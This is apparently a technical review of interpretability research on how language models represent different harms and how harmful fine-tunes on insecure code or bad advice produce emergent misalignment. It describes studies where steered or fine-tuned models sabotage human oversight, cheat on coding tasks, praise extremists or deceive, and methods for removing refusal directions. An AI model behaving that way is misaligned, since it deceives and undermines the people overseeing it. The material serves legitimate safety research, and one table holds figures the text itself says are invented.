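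The cosine between unrelated categories depends on the lengths of the means, so subtracting 0.5 from every cosine would not correct for it. If the harmless mean is b times as long as each category mean, that cosine is b² / (1 + b²), which is 0.2 when b is one half and 0.8 when b is 2. Small samples can also inflate the cosine. Even if harmful and harmless prompts had identical true means, ten prompts per category and one shared set of ten harmless prompts would give a typical cosine of about 0.5, because every category direction would contain the same sampling error from the harmless set.

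### Fifty-five harms and ten harmless prompts

An influential claim that harm is nearly one-dimensional comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts, and all the probes used the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general-purpose instructions. Shah and colleagues took the probes' weights as the category directions and found that these directions had an effective rank of 1 at the 95% threshold in every layer except the second to last. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave a similar result, but only at lower thresholds.

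Under the simple assumptions above, the shared harmless set alone would not produce this result. With that set alone, the first pattern would cover 51% of the variance, and it would take 50 patterns to reach 95%. For one pattern to cover 95%, the part common to all 55 directions would have to be about 4.3 times as long as the part specific to each category. This calculation is only a rough guide, because probe weights are not simple differences between means.

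A common part that large does not have to represent harm. All the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so every probe could use any consistent difference between the two, such as tone or sentence structure. The probes' directions also barely reflected how the harms are related. When Shah and colleagues sorted the directions into clusters and compared these with the harms' broader categories, the average agreement was 0.0003 and the highest in any layer was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A representation of harm in general could produce this result, but so could a difference between the two collections or the noise from using only ten prompts per harm.

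Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so one direction per harm did not contain all the usable information. The new probes' directions also had an effective rank of 1, though some layers reached this only at a threshold of 84%.

A new probe can still detect harm after the first probe's direction is removed, even if harm has no second, separate representation. Suppose the harmful and harmless means differ by (1, 1), but the first probe has weights of (1, 0), so it uses only the first number. Removing that direction leaves the means differing by (0, 1), and a new probe can use the second number.

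Removing the difference between the means leaves much less for a new classifier to find. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this in four instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. Before the removal, a fitted direction ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. A direction fitted afterwards did so 60% of the time on average, where 50% is chance. That figure was 78% with activations from the prompt's last token instead of the maximum over all its tokens. The two studies used different models and parts of the network, so the choice of what to remove may not fully explain why their results differ.

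Interventions on the 55 directions had mixed results. Removing all of them from Llama's activations raised its share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts only from 89% to 91%. But steering along their strongest shared pattern cut the success rate of an automated attack against Llama from 94% to 50%. The same attack succeeded every time against Qwen, with or without steering.

### Giving each harm its own harmless prompts

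A test for harmful prompts can easily pick up ordinary differences between prompt collections instead. Llorente-Saguer found that checking for a final full stop separated AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions, from Alpaca almost perfectly. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation before measuring anything.

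Differences in phrasing are harder to remove than differences in punctuation. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from generic harmless ones. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions of two of the prompt collections, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A direction found by comparing harmful prompts with generic harmless ones may therefore represent the style of the harmful prompts more than their content.

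A copy of the model from before training provides another check, because it cannot have learned anything about harm. Maruyama, Pace and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, compared seven kinds of harm with one harmless source, Alpaca, at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. In the finished model, financial crime, violence, non-violent crime and drugs were relatively close together, privacy violations stood apart, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Some of this pattern was already visible when the weights were still random, probably because some categories share more words than others. But the cosines changed most during early training, so shared vocabulary does not fully explain the final pattern. The change since initialization is still better evidence of learned structure than the final cosines alone.

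The best solution is to give each harmful prompt its own harmless counterpart, as Park and colleagues did. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, used matched pairs to compare two risks in the records of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The first risk was openly harmful content, and the second was a tool call that was unsafe in context. For the second risk, the records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. The directions for the two risks had a cosine similarity near zero through most layers of the models.

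A cosine near zero can also result from noise in the estimated directions. To check for this, Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each risk into random halves and computed a direction from each half. The two directions for the same risk had a cosine of 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model, so noise cannot explain the low cosine between the directions for different risks. Each direction also ranked unsafe records above safe ones less accurately for the other risk than for its own.

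The same halves can correct a similarity that noise has lowered. If r₁ is the cosine between two independent estimates of one category's direction and r₂ is the same for another category, then approximately

true cosine = measured cosine / √(r₁r₂)

where every estimate uses the same number of prompts. Suppose that the two malware estimates have a cosine of 0.5, as do the two extremism estimates. A measured cosine of 0.45 between malware and extremism would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.9. With only a few prompts per category, a researcher could easily mistake nearly identical harms for distinct ones.

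### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

Chat models normally refuse harmful requests, and they use much the same words whether the topic is malware or hate speech. The activations for the two topics might therefore look alike because the model is about to refuse both, even if it detects them differently.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognition of harm from refusal by recording activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that the chat format adds after the request. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so they also tested harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. Activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request,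 but resembled those for other accepted requests at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only around 0.1.

Steering supported the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a question for which recognition and refusal would lead to opposite answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, then asked whether the request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the request was about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

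A reader of an online account by Zhao and colleagues objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just bring out words associated with refusing. This weakens the evidence about what the refusal direction represents, but not the finding that the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake.

Llorente-Saguer found further evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separable in small models from four families. Each family included a version from which other people had removed the refusal direction, and harmful prompts remained almost exactly as easy to detect in those versions. The measured harm direction also depended heavily on the choice of tokens. In the same layer, a direction computed from the maximum over the prompt's tokens was about 73 degrees from one computed from the last token (a cosine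 of about 0.3). A malware direction measured one way and an extremism direction measured the other could therefore look distinct even if the model represented both harms identically. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and describes a training method that ties them together.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions did. A researcher who looks only at the end of the whole prompt might therefore overestimate how similar the model's representations of harmfulness are across categories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment might occur because fine-tuning changes the shared representation of refusal. That could explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request makes it accept others, but it doesn't explain the insecure-code models well, because they typically still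 refused such requests.

### What is left after removing general harm

Park and colleagues avoided the shared-baseline problem by writing 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of 11 categories, 20 from each of five subcategories. They used the same taxonomy as Shah and colleagues. It includes malware, tailored financial advice, and a category for hate, harassment and violence that has terrorism and extremism as a subcategory. One malware pair contrasts a request for help coding a virus that deletes files with a request for help coding a tool that backs them up. The three models were Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Park and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, but they recorded activations at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found a representation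 of harmfulness rather than refusal.

A further set of 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all the categories, gave a general harm direction g. If v is a category's direction and ĝ is g scaled to length 1, the category's residual is

r = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

Removing the general-harm component from a category's direction leaves a residual that is always at right angles to the general-harm direction in the layer where the researcher computes it.

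Park and colleagues then tested whether the residuals still represented harmfulness. They added each residual to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the models the "Certainly" or "No" question from Zhao and colleagues. If a residual contained only the topic of its category, the models should have kept answering "No".

| Categories | Increase in "Certainly" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence; adult content | Largest in all three models |
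| Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation | Smaller |
| Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice | Weak or near zero |

The models ranked the categories in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. This agreement between separately developed models is unlikely to be chance, but it could partly reflect the prompts, which came from one taxonomy.

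These results fit a shared core with topic-specific parts better than a single representation or 11 separate ones. Most of the effect of the malware and financial-advice directions on harm judgments seems to come from the general direction, while the hate direction has a further part that also makes harmless requests look harmful to the model. But only a fifth of the hate pairs were about extremism, so racial abuse or another subcategory could be responsible. The hate residual might also introduce hateful subject matter, which the model would then judge harmful in the ordinary way. Adding a direction for harmless discussion of the same groups would help rule this out.

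Park and colleagues steered each model with residuals that were all scaled to the same length, so a residual with a strong effect might be only a small part of its category's direction. They also had to steer Qwen more strongly than the other two models, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared between models.

Some residuals made the models refuse harmless instructions, but the models agreed less about which ones did so most, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 for the same three pairs. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked only fifth in Llama. In Qwen, the hate residual raised harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points and caused refusals for 1.0% of the instructions, while the illegal-activity residual raised judgments by only 5.1 points but caused refusals for 7.1%. The residual that raised harm judgments more thus seems to have caused fewer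 refusals, which would support the distinction Zhao and colleagues make between recognizing harm and refusing. These refusal rates amount to only about one and seven instructions out of roughly 100, so the difference is weak evidence by itself, but Park and colleagues found the same general patterns with a second set of 100 instructions.

### Orthogonality at one layer does not prove separation

Park and colleagues also added a residual at a single layer and measured how closely the activations in all the later layers aligned with the general harm direction. Most residuals increased the cosine between the activations and that direction, usually by more than five random directions did, though these were also at right angles to general harm. If the residuals were separate from general harm throughout the model, they should have had no more effect than the random directions. The increase was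 typically largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the strength of the steering.

This is possible because each layer mixes the numbers it receives. Suppose general harm is (1, 0) and a category residual is (0, 2), so their cosine is 0. If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, the residual becomes (1, 2), which has a cosine of about 0.45 with (1, 0). The two properties would look unrelated in measurements from the first layer, even though the residual contributes to general harm in the next.

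The hate residual may therefore make harmless requests look harmful by activating the general harm direction in later layers. To test this, a researcher could add the residual and then remove the general direction from every later layer. If the model still answered "Certainly", the residual would be working through a separate mechanism.

The random directions are a fairly weak control, because later layers may respond little to a direction that ordinary text never produces. The difference between harmless cooking prompts and harmless gardening prompts would be a stronger control. In the strongest condition, the added residual was also 60% as long as the activation, a much bigger change than a normal prompt might cause.

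Different harms can also become detectable at different layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured how closely activations match a harm direction in every layer. The match passed the paper's threshold at about layer 7 for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but only at about layer 19 for social stereotypes. A comparison at layer 10 might therefore miss a resemblance that appears later. Researchers should compare categories across all layers and steer at several of them before concluding that two harms are separate.

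Another approach is to compare the weights a model needs to produce each kind of harmful output. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues found substantial overlap between the weights for malware and those for physical harm, but almost none between the weights for harmful output and those for answering trivia questions. Because the trivia comparison provides a measured baseline for unrelated tasks, this is some of the clearest evidence that an ordinary model uses some of the same weights for different kinds of harm.

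However, these measurements all use harmful requests, whereas the usual training sets pair innocent requests with harmful replies. Fine-tuning could therefore change a model along a different direction from the one it uses to recognize malware and extremism.

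## Comparing what different harmful fine-tunes change inside the model

Researchers can test whether training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice change a model in the same way by representing each change as a direction and measuring the cosine similarity between them. The similarity should be near 1 if both changes reflect a single disposition, or at the value expected for unrelated directions if the mechanisms are separate. Published figures range from below zero to about 0.9, partly because researchers have extracted the directions in different ways and compared different training sets.

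### Extracting a direction

One method runs the same text through the fine-tuned copy and the original model. Let h₀(x) be the original model's average activation over text x at a chosen layer, and h_i(x) the same for the copy trained on source harm i. The direction is

s_i = average over texts of [h_i(x) − h₀(x)]

Both models read identical words, so the text cannot cause the difference. But the direction includes everything the training changed, such as a new habit of writing code. Suppose that three of the numbers in an activation represent harmfulness, code format and advice format. Training on insecure code shifts them by (1, 3, 0), and training on bad medical advice shifts them by (1, 0, 3). Both add the same harmfulness, yet the cosine between the two shifts is only 0.1. If training a harmless copy on good medical advice shifted the numbers by (0, 0, 3), the cosine between that shift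 and the one from bad medical advice would be 0.95.

Matched controls correct for this. Subtracting the secure-code copy's shift, (0, 3, 0), from the insecure-code copy's leaves (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the good-advice copy's shift from the bad-advice copy's leaves the same vector, so the cosine rises to 1. Each source harm needs its own control. If the researcher subtracted the same control copy's shift from both, the two directions would share that copy's peculiarities, and unrelated harms could again have a cosine of about 0.5.

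Another method uses a single fine-tuned model that gives good answers to some questions and misaligned answers to others. The researcher subtracts the average activation over the good answers from the average over the misaligned ones to get a direction. This cancels out any habit that affects all the answers equally, but not the subject matter of the misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues noticed that code-trained copies of GPT-4o were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while advice-trained copies were more likely to give harmful advice. Directions from these two kinds of copy could therefore differ only because their misaligned answers cover different subjects. Having every copy read the same set of good and misaligned answers would avoid this problem.

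### The claim that the directions converge

Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted directions from single fine-tuned models in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Li and colleagues report that directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which Soligo and colleagues took as evidence that harmful fine-tunes converge on one representation of misalignment. Nadaf reports that the similarities exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers and that every fine-tuned copy started from the same released model.

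Li and colleagues suspected that the agreement depended on the choice of training sets. In the original model's activations, the medical, financial and extreme-sports sets are close together, and insecure code is much farther away. So they extracted directions from copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on a wider range of data, including the sets they had rewritten in another format.

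| Model | Training sets compared | Same format? | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | Yes | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | No | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | No | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Yes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
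| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | No | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | No | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Format predicts these cosines better than content does. The medical direction is closer to the direction from unpopular aesthetic preferences than to the one from the same medical content written as code. Most of the agreement disappeared when the format changed, which would not be expected if the 0.80 cosine reflected a general representation of misalignment. That explanation is still possible, because aesthetic preferences also cause some misalignment.

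The results fit the spread-by-similarity hypothesis, which predicts higher cosines for more similar training sets. They are also evidence against the idea that a single direction causes all emergent misalignment, as is the finding that removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained Olmo made it more misaligned.

As with the directions for harmful topics, noise could explain some of the low values. If two training runs on insecure code gave directions with a cosine of 0.1, and two runs on medical advice gave 0.9, the measured cosine between the code and medical directions would be only about 0.3 even if the underlying directions were identical. The code direction is more likely to be noisy, because insecure code usually produces fewer misaligned answers to average. Li and colleagues' ranges show how much each cosine varies across layers, but not across training runs. The layers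 of one copy share the quirks of its training run, so a narrow range doesn't guarantee that a new copy would give the same result.

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues also trained the medical version of Olmo for longer, with three passes over 5,000 examples compared with one pass over 6,000 examples for the coding version. A longer run on code might have produced a clearer direction.

### Why random directions are too weak a null

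Nadaf compared the changes in three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that Turner and colleagues had trained on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. After subtracting a component that any such changes would share, the average cosine similarity between them was 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers. This supports the convergence claim for advice, but none of the three copies was trained on code.

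Random directions in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, but Nadaf used a stricter null value of 0.11, which came from random adapters that matched the real ones. This null value is about eight times as high because an adapter's effect passes through the model's existing weights, which tend to push activations in some directions more than others. Subtracting the common component lowered the agreement from 0.16 to 0.11 for the random adapters, but agreement stayed at 0.90 for the real ones.

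Even 0.11 is a lenient standard, because random adapters have not learned from any text. Real text made a large difference in another of Nadaf's measurements, which compares the first training step on a dataset with the weight change that would make misaligned answers more likely relative to good ones. The cosine was about 0.000003 for a random step and 0.019 for insecure code, more than 6,000 times as large. That gap is weak evidence that insecure code pushes the model toward misalignment, because ordinary harmless chat scored 0.023 and a scrambled version of the insecure code scored 0.032. To isolate intent, the insecure code can be compared with the same code requested for teaching, which scored only about 7% lower.

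A better null value for the three advice-trained copies would come from copies trained on good medical, financial and sports advice. If those copies agreed at 0.85, most of the 0.90 agreement would reflect training on advice in general. If they agreed at 0.2, the 0.90 would be strong evidence that the three harms have something in common.

### Reckless and careful speakers in the untouched model

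Nadaf also looked for a shared structure in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model generated a reply to a question under neutral instructions. It then processed that reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as giving "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after one that described the writer as careful and helpful. The reply was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer.

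Nadaf did this with 12 questions and 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Recording the difference at 24 layers gave 288 differences per domain, and the four strongest patterns among them became that domain's subspace. If U_a and U_b are matrices whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

overlap = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖² / 4

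where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It is an average of squared cosines, so an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7.

The average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with 4/5,120 = 0.00078 for random subspaces. Code was not an outlier, since the lowest overlap, between medicine and code, was 0.479 and the highest, between finance and sports, was 0.545. On this measure, the model represents reckless coding and reckless medical advice in similar ways.

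Describing the overlap as 657 times the random value exaggerates the evidence. Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions of writing style (such as formal or casual) and topic. The average overlap between domains was 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, so the model represents recklessness across domains less consistently than style and only slightly more consistently than topic. Any instruction may affect the model similarly in medicine and in code, particularly since the descriptions of the writers were all variations on one sentence.

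Nadaf argues that these overlaps should not be ranked against one another, because formality looks much the same in any domain. Nadaf instead tested whether recklessness is just a kind of style, by combining the four domains' subspaces into an eight-direction core for each type of description. The recklessness core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, both below a limit of 0.30 set in advance. About 82% of the recklessness core therefore lies outside the style core, although 0.182 is far above the random value of 0.0016.

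What the domains share beyond style and topic does not necessarily represent harm. One version of the recklessness subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Some of what the domains share may therefore be a departure from that character, which would also occur if the prompt described a different character, such as a pirate or a bored teenager.

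These measurements show how the model, before any fine-tuning, responds to a description. They do not show that fine-tuning on insecure code changes the model along the same directions. Nadaf tested how the subspace affects behavior by removing and injecting it, but the main removal experiments used models trained on bad advice.

### Six vectors from three groups

In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared directions from six misaligned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Turner and colleagues had trained three of them, on medical, financial and sports advice, and Andy Arditi had trained a second medical copy. Hunter had trained the other two, one on openly malicious replies and one on helpful replies full of profanity.

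The directions formed three pairs. The directions from the two medical copies had a cosine similarity of 0.853, those from finance and sports had 0.746, and those from profanity and malice had 0.412. Directions from different pairs had cosines near zero or negative, including −0.235 for medicine and profanity. The average medical direction was 100.2 degrees from the average of the profanity and malice directions.

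Hunter's draft interprets these results in two incompatible ways. The introduction describes "a dominant shared component" that accounts for 60% to 80% of the similarity, with the rest specific to each domain, but the draft concludes that there are several independent mechanisms and no shared core. If a common component made up 60% of the squared length of every direction, no two directions could have a cosine below 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even if their remaining parts were exact opposites. The measured cosine of −0.235 is below that limit, so the directions can't all share a component that large. The strongest pattern across the six directions, which accounted for 48.5% of the variance, had medicine at one end and profanity and malice at the other, with finance and sports near the middle. It therefore represents a difference between the copies rather than something they share.

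The conclusion that the mechanisms are independent is also doubtful. Hunter found little in common between the medical copy and the finance and sports copies, whereas Li and colleagues measured 0.77 between medicine and finance in Olmo, and Nadaf found an agreement of 0.90 among all three kinds of advice in Qwen. Format cannot explain this difference, since all three sets consist of advice. The choice of layer might explain it, because Hunter took each direction from the layer where it steered its model most effectively, and those layers varied slightly. The direction for the same property can differ between layers, so comparing across layers can lower the cosine. Llama might also represent these harms differently from the other models. Each direction came from a single training run, although the close match between the two medical copies suggests that at least the medical direction can be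 reproduced.

The split between the advice copies and the other two, profanity and malicious, may also come from differences in training, because Hunter trained only those two. The profanity data, for instance, consisted of questions on randomly chosen Wikipedia topics, not requests for advice. Training a medical copy with Hunter's procedure would help distinguish the effect of the kind of harm from the effect of how each group trained its models.

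Steering showed that the profanity and medical directions can affect some of the same behavior despite their low cosine similarity at one layer, perhaps because later layers combine them. By Hunter's measure, directions from the profanity and malicious copies were 57% to 64% effective at steering Turner and colleagues' models, while directions from those models were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's. To explain the difference, Hunter suggests that the wide range of Wikipedia topics produced a more general direction. Training had also moved Hunter's copies much further from the original Llama, with an average similarity to it of 0.15 against 0.61 for Turner and colleagues' copies, so a direction of fixed length might have had less effect on them. Hunter does not directly test either explanation in the draft.

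### Features that many fine-tunes share

A single cosine summarizes everything that changed, so it can hide a small change that two copies share. Wang and colleagues separated the changes with a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large collection. If an activation is 4 times feature A plus 1 times feature B before fine-tuning, and 6 times A plus 1 times B afterwards, fine-tuning has strengthened A and left B unchanged. Because only a few features are active at once, researchers can often tell what one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

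Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before it was trained as an assistant. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features and uses 64 for each word or piece of a word. They ran the original and fine-tuned assistants on the same 44 prompts and calculated how much more active each feature was after fine-tuning. They then steered the original assistant with the 1,000 features that looked most promising and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

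The toxic persona feature was the strongest of the ten. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, whether they had been trained on code or on any of the kinds of advice. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, too little to produce any misaligned answers on the main test. The insecure-code and health copies therefore shared an internal change that was not yet visible in their behavior.

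Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. The feature did not become very active in copies trained on text written by people, even when those copies gave incoherent answers that the judge classed as misaligned. It became more active in copies that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although they scored zero on the main misalignment test.

Other features differed between training sets. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The copy trained on insecure code had the most unusual combination of active features and the most unusual mix of bad behaviors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how they generated the code data.

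Steering gave some evidence that the features affect different harms. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with a feature for deception, one for descriptions of crimes, and the toxic persona feature. All three made the model more likely to sabotage human oversight and to invent facts about events it could not know. The deception and crime features also made it more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, but the toxic persona feature did not.

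These results fit a shared core with specific parts better than a single disposition. But most are single dissociations, and the missing effects could be small rather than absent. The selection procedure also favors shared features. Wang and colleagues ranked features by their average increase across nine misaligned copies of the model, so a feature that rose only after training on code would have needed a large increase to make the list. They report that any one misaligned copy was enough to identify the most important features, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

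### Why the results on code disagree

Bad medical advice and insecure code look closely related in Nadaf's untouched model, where their overlap is equivalent to a cosine of about 0.69, but unrelated in Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Olmo, where the cosine is −0.04. In GPT-4o, they share the toxic persona feature but differ in other features.

These results can all be correct. A model may represent recklessness similarly in medicine and programming even if some harmful training sets don't affect that representation. Fine-tuning on code could strengthen a toxic persona while making larger changes of other kinds, as in the example where two copies shared all their harmfulness and still had a cosine of 0.1. The small shared part could still cause most of the misaligned answers, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

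Even within one model, results can depend on what is measured. Nadaf notes that Soligo and colleagues compared the misalignment direction in a model's activations with the direction written into them by the rank-1 adapter that had made the model misaligned. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.04, but by layer 40 the cosine between their effects had risen to 0.42. Two directions with a low cosine at one layer can therefore still have a common effect at later layers.

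Insecure code also misaligns GPT-4o much more reliably than it misaligns most open models, so the shared feature might be strong in GPT-4o and weak in Olmo. Measuring the copy of Olmo fine-tuned on insecure code with its own sparse autoencoder would test this. It would be simpler to calculate how much of that copy's change lies in a recklessness subspace extracted from the original Olmo.

A decisive comparison would use one model that both insecure code and bad medical advice reliably misalign, and would teach it each harm in each format. Li and colleagues have already rewritten both training sets, but the cosines they report do not include any between two different harms that are both in code. Three comparisons are especially informative:

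| Training sets compared | Harms share a disposition | Format determines the direction | Each harm has its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice, both written as code | High | High | Low |
| Insecure code as code and medical advice as advice | High | Low | Low |
| Medical advice in both formats | High | Low | High |

The researcher should run every copy on the same text, subtract a matched control from each direction, and compare the resulting directions layer by layer. Several training runs per dataset would show how noisy the directions are. The null value should come from unrelated changes to harmless data, such as making the replies more formal in a coding set and more cheerful in a medical set. If those changes produce directions with a cosine of 0.3, the directions for two harms need a cosine well above 0.3 to be evidence of a link between them.

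None of these studies extracted a direction from a model trained on extremist writing, so the same design would need to add it as a third source harm to test the links to extremist content. Hunter's malicious copy comes closest, but general malice could affect a model differently from sympathy for a particular movement.

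## Removing the shared part to see which harms disappear

To find out what the change shared by two fine-tuned models does, a researcher has to remove it and see which harms disappear. Cosine similarity, whether high or low, is not enough to tell whether the shared change causes the models' harmful answers.

### The cross-removal table

The researcher takes a component from a model trained on source harm i, such as a direction, a subspace or a set of weights, and removes it from a model trained on source harm k. They then measure every test harm in the second model, along with ordinary abilities such as programming. Doing this for every pair of source harms, and again with random components of the same size, fills a table like this one, in which the rates are invented:

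| Component removed | Code model: deception | Code model: praise for extremists | Medical model: deception | Medical model: praise for extremists | Programming tests passed, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 12% | 36% | 15% | 70% |
| From insecure code | 8% | 3% | 20% | 8% | 69% |
| From medical advice | 17% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 69% |
| Random, same size | 29% | 12% | 35% | 15% | 70% |

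Here, removing either component reduces both harms in both models, but works best in the model the component came from. This is consistent with the two components sharing a core while also having parts specific to each kind of training. If removing the code component had left the medical model's rates of the two harms at 36% and 15%, the two kinds of training would seem to cause harm through different components.

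The table can also show whether the test harms can be separated from each other. Suppose removing one component eliminated praise for extremists but left deception unchanged, while removing another did the reverse. The two harms could then be changed separately, whichever training set had produced them. Most removal experiments on emergent misalignment report only a single rate, so they test whether a component matters across training sets, but not which harms depend on it.

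A control that removes the same number of random directions can still remove much less of the activation. Four random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions contain on average 4/5,120, or about 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. Four directions that the model uses heavily contain much more, so removing them disturbs the model more, whatever they represent. A stricter control would remove directions that contain just as much of the activation but represent something harmless, such as formality.

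Researchers also have to choose what replaces the removed component. Setting the component to zero may give it a value it never normally has. Substituting its value from the original model undoes only what fine-tuning changed.

### Removing directions from a trained model

Early results supported a shared cause. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a direction from one fine-tuned copy of a model could suppress misaligned behaviour in other fine-tuned copies.

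Li and colleagues tried this with two less similar domains, medical advice and insecure code. Their copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction at one layer cut the rate to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

This counts against a single direction that has the same effect in both models. The two kinds of training could still share a mechanism, because the code direction may have affected the medical model's harmfulness. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers produce harm in proportion to their sum. If the medical model's activation is (3, −2), the sum is 1. Removing the code direction, (0, 1), leaves (3, 0) and raises the sum to 3. Both numbers affect harm through the same later computation, but removing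 the second increases harm because its value was negative in the medical model. If this explanation is right, adding the code direction to the medical model should also increase harm, which could be tested.

The result is also less certain than the size of the increase suggests. The rates come from the eight usual questions, each of which can contribute up to 12.5 points, so different answers to one question could account for the whole 10.8-point rise. The comparison does not include removing a random direction, so it cannot show how much doing so would change the rate.

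*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* shows that random interventions can have noticeable effects. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a different kind of bad advice. They put each attention head's output from a copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations toward the copy's misalignment direction. For each copy, they picked the five of 368 heads with the largest effect, then replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's while the copy was writing its answers.

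| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced, average of ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads had a larger effect than replacing any of the random sets, and it did not make the answers less coherent. But in the medical copy, replacing random heads produced about a third of the reduction that replacing the selected heads did, so without this control the selected heads would have looked more important than they are. All of these rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

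Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies, so the researchers could test whether one copy's heads could replace another's. They measured how strongly each copy preferred a misaligned answer over an aligned one, as the difference in average log-probability per token. For the financial copy, this preference was 0.013. Replacing its three shared heads with the original model's lowered it to −0.107, while using the medical copy's heads instead gave −0.037. The medical heads restored about 0.07 of the 0.12 lost, or a little under 60%. Across all six pairings, the average recovery ranged from 59% to 119%.

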